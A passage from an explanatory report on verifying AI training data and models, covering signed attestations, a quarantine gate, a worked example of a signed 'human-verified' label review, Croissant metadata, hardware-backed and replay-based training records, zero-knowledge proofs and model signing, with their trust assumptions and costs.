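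The training claims go into in-toto statements signed through Sigstore, and the release claims go into an AI bill of materials, bundled with scan reports and signatures.

The gate first checks the file's format and whether it can load safely. It then verifies any signatures and statements, scans for malicious code, and can use reports from tools that monitor the file as it runs. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons.

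In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format. If a test in an isolated environment then shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

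The gate verifies signatures only "when present", because Tan and colleagues don't assume that every file has trustworthy records, so each organisation has to choose how strict to be. A strict gate would quarantine much of what is on public sites, but publishers would have little reason to sign anything if the gate were lenient.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and reports no measurements of overhead. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay at each stage, false alarms on harmless files, and how often staff make exceptions to the rules. The exception rate could be the most revealing, because a check enforces very little if people routinely override it.

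None of the twelve claims covers whether a dataset's labels are correct. The first training claim identifies the dataset, so a model trained on mislabelled data could pass with perfect records. But in-toto allows new kinds of claim, and a dataset maker could write one for human review.

### A signed "human-verified" statement

The following example is invented for this report. A company has 10,000 customer messages in a file, each with a label for the kind of complaint. Two reviewers check a random sample of 500 labels and find five errors. The review manager signs this statement:

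| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | `messages.csv`, with its SHA-256 digest |
| Predicate type | human review of labels |
| Guideline version | 2.3 |
| Reviewers per sampled row | 2 |
| Rows in the dataset | 10,000 |
| Sample size | 500, chosen at random |
| Errors found | 5 |
| Expiry date | 1 December 2027 |

The gate accepts the file as "human-verified" only if:

- the digest matches and an approved person signed the statement
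- the guideline version is current and the statement hasn't expired
- at least two people reviewed each sampled row
- the upper 95% limit on the error rate is no higher than 3%.

The estimated error rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.1%, so the gate allows the file.

Suppose a colleague corrects the label in row 4,817. The file's digest no longer matches the one in the statement, so the gate blocks the file. Blocking is a sensible default because the gate can't distinguish a correction from sabotage, but repeating the whole review for one row would be wasteful. The manager could instead sign a new statement that cites the old review and lists the changed rows. Even if every changed row were wrong, 90 changes would add at most 0.9 percentage points to the error rate, keeping its upper limit just within 3%.

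The digest also prevents the statement from applying to altered copies. If somebody translates the messages into Korean and keeps the labels, as KorNLI did with English sentence pairs, the translation needs its own statement.

Suppose the reviewers had checked only 50 rows and found no errors. The estimated error rate would be 0%, which looks better than 1%, but the upper limit would be 5.8%, so the gate would quarantine the file until the reviewers had checked more rows. A sample of 99 rows without an error would be enough.

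Finally, suppose the reviewers never opened the file and the manager made up the numbers. The digest matches, the signature is valid and every number satisfies the rules, so the gate allows the file.

| What happened | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Five errors in 500 rows | Upper limit of 2.1% | Allow |
| One row changed after signing | Wrong digest | Block |
| No errors in 50 rows | Upper limit of 5.8% | Quarantine |
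| The reviewers did no work | Nothing wrong | Allow |

A signature shows who made a statement and which bytes the statement describes, but it doesn't show that the reviewers did the check well. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues that a signed record of how a file was produced shouldn't automatically count as proof that the file meets a requirement.

Signing still helps against dishonesty because it leaves evidence of who made the claim. If 10% of the labels were wrong, an outsider who rechecked 100 random rows would find about ten errors, rather than the one expected from the statement. The manager could hardly blame the difference on chance or on a later change to the file. How much this deters people depends on whether anyone rechecks the data and whether the signer has anything to lose.

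The company could also make lying harder. Somebody other than the reviewers could plant known errors and sign a separate statement of how many the reviewers caught. To stop the reviewers from choosing easy rows, the company could log the file's digest, then select the sample using a public random number published afterwards. An outside organisation could sign the result of its own recheck. These people could still collude, but a dishonest manager could no longer produce the whole record alone.

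### Croissant

A gate can apply rules only to machine-readable information. Croissant, a format from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, describes datasets in a form that programs can use. According to *Croissant* (2024), publishers can add these descriptions without converting their existing files.

Croissant's responsible-AI extension can hold much of the same information as a datasheet. According to the Open Data Institute, the extension is optional and has places to record how the makers collected and processed the data, their sampling decisions, and the dataset's uses and limitations. Google Research's *Croissant* also lists data labelling and describes a Python library that validates Croissant files.

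Validation can show that a description follows the format, for example that it has the required fields and that its references to files and columns make sense, but not that its account of the labelling is true. The maker can write "three trained annotators reviewed every row" as free text, and the description will be valid even if nobody reviewed anything. A field that requires a number would also accept a false one.

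NeurIPS recommended Croissant files for its dataset papers in 2024, and according to a conference presentation, Hugging Face and Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, generate them automatically. A site can work out column names and file types from the data, but usually only the dataset's makers know how people labelled it. Automatic generation therefore probably does little to fill in the fields that would support a "human-verified" label.

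MLCommons published version 1.1 of its Croissant format in January 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). According to its announcement, the additions include records of a dataset's origins and usage policies that programs can act on (MLCommons, 2026). A data loader could use these policies to refuse a dataset that forbids commercial use. This would make licence terms much easier to enforce, but only if publishers enter the right terms, and many licence tags on Hugging Face are missing or wrong.

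A dataset's maker could combine Croissant with attestations by signing the digests of both the dataset and its Croissant description. Readers would then know who vouched for the description and which version of the data it covers.

### Records made by the training platform

A developer can lie in a signed account of a training run, so the account has the same weakness as the review manager's statement. The computer system that runs the training could make the record instead.

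*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that takes an engineer's model, dataset and training settings, runs the training, and signs digests of the inputs and outputs. The developer can't simply invent the record, but readers have to trust the platform. The prototype signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses secure hardware to reduce the trust needed in the platform's operator. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or alter, and can sign a measurement of the software inside. Atlas runs each stage of a model's development in such an area, then signs a record containing digests of the stage's inputs and outputs. The record also contains digests of the records for earlier stages, so a reader can trace the model back through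 them. An extended version of Rekor stores the results.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. That increase is small, but readers must trust the chip maker, the organisation that runs the log and whoever verifies the records. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. The prototype's secure hardware protects the main processor but not the graphics chips on which developers mostly train large models. Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer chips with similar protections to close this gap.

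### Replaying a few steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every step of training but rechecks only a small sample. Training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small updates. For each update, the system records fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with a digest of the data. It links these records in a chain and replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether they give the recorded result.

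Computing a full digest of billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the system combines each block of weights into a much smaller set of numbers and takes a digest of those. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves these numbers the same can't be confined to a few weights, so a cheater has to make a broad change, which is easier to detect.

If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of replaying at least one of *k* dishonest updates is

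1 − 0.99ᵏ

Replaying a random 1% of training updates has a 1% chance of catching a single dishonest update, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. A single dishonest update will usually go undetected, but it has little opportunity to change the model. In Liu and Sharma's tests, replaying 1% of updates almost always caught data tampering on a scale that earlier research had found could corrupt a model.

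Training a two-billion-parameter model while recording the process took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times the memory. At that rate, a 30-day run would take nearly 36 days. The test used two graphics chips that spent part of their time waiting for each other, and the recording system did some of its work during those waits. The leading models are far larger and train on many more chips, so their overhead could be quite different.

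The system can also be used to check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data. A reader could use this to find out whether a developer had trained on the test questions, which Hugging Face's score badge doesn't show. But the check looks for exact text, so it would presumably miss a paraphrased question.

Liu and Sharma's weakest assumption is that the trainer can't forge the behaviour of the program that signs the records or extract its code. The program runs on the trainer's own computer, and they rely on its code being deliberately hard to understand. A determined trainer with full control of the computer has plenty of time to try. Their formal proof assumes stronger cryptography, but they chose the obfuscated program because it is faster.

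### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could use one to show that a stated calculation on a fixed dataset produced a particular model, while keeping the dataset secret.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces such a proof for every step of a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, a value that fixes the data without revealing it. Each proof shows that the step used examples from that dataset and followed the declared settings. The system combines the proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in less than a fifth of a second.

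Producing the proofs is much slower. Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many weights the fine-tuning could change, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 or 87 hours. The trained models were also slightly worse at predicting text, because the proofs require simplified arithmetic.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size of Akgül and colleagues' model as not reported, which makes these times hard to interpret. For another system, it gives proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps of fine-tuning alone would take two to four weeks.

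The proofs can also show that a developer followed rules about the data, such as using only data under certain licences or limiting medical examples to 5% of the total. But they rely on tags attached to the data for each example's licence and category. A developer who trained on the pirated books in Books3 could therefore have produced a valid proof that it used only data tagged "MIT".

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to save time by not proving the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset. The model's provider then proves three things about the fine-tuned model:

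- The provider has a valid signature on the description.
- The provider has correctly calculated how the fine-tuned weights differ from the original ones.
- Certain check values combine that difference with random-looking numbers derived from the signature and description.

The proof depends on an honest authority. A more serious weakness is that none of the three conditions seems to require that the dataset influenced the weights. A provider with a signed dataset could apparently train on other data and then do the same calculations. Namazi and colleagues' formal test for forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed, so this substitution would not count as one.

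How long ZKPROV takes to produce a proof is also unclear. Namazi and colleagues report 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop for models with 8 to 32 layers. They give the same three timings for one, two and three datasets with an 8-layer model, and a comparison with other systems puts the time at 122 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed for individual training steps in another way, by proving that a model with fixed but secret weights achieves a claimed result on texts the auditor supplies. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation the proof covers on a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long training took. This could be useful for checking performance, but *zkLLMPoT* calls it a "proof of training", which readers might wrongly take to mean that it shows which data the developer used.

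| System | What it records or proves | What a reader must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' gate | Signed claims about training and release | The signers and the gate's operator | Not measured |
| Atlas | Software, inputs and outputs at each stage | The chip maker, the log's operator and the verifier | Under 8% more training time |
| Training Witnesses | Data and updates, with 1% replayed | That the trainer can't forge the signing program | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
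| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every fine-tuning step | The cryptography, the software and the data's tags | 17–31 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | A link between a model and a signed dataset description | The authority, and that the provider really used the dataset | 0.8–1.5 or 122 seconds per proof |

For most developers, Atlas or Training Witnesses would be much more practical than proving every step. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the stakes are high and nobody is willing to trust the hardware or the trainer.

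None of these systems can confirm that an annotator read a message carefully. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found that no one had yet built a fully verifiable process from raw data to a model's answers. One gap was the stage at which developers turn raw data into a training set. Better cryptography could verify the programs used at that stage, but not a person's judgement, because a computer can't rerun it.

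### Signed models on public sites

Developers already use the simplest of these methods, signing a model's files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that works with models of any size or format. The signer can use Sigstore or an ordinary pair of keys. One command signs the model, and another checks it against the supposed signer's identity (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

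NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue as part of its publishing process. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle has integrated the same signing standard. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (March 2026) includes NVIDIA's experience in its guidance for other companies.

These signatures protect users from altered files and from impostors who publish under a company's name. They don't show whether the model is safe or whether anyone checked its training data. No major public site appears to require a signed record of human review before a publisher can label a dataset "human-verified".

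Even when a model is signed, the person downloading the files often has to run the signature check. A company could automate the check by adding it to the software that loads its models and setting that software to reject unsigned files.
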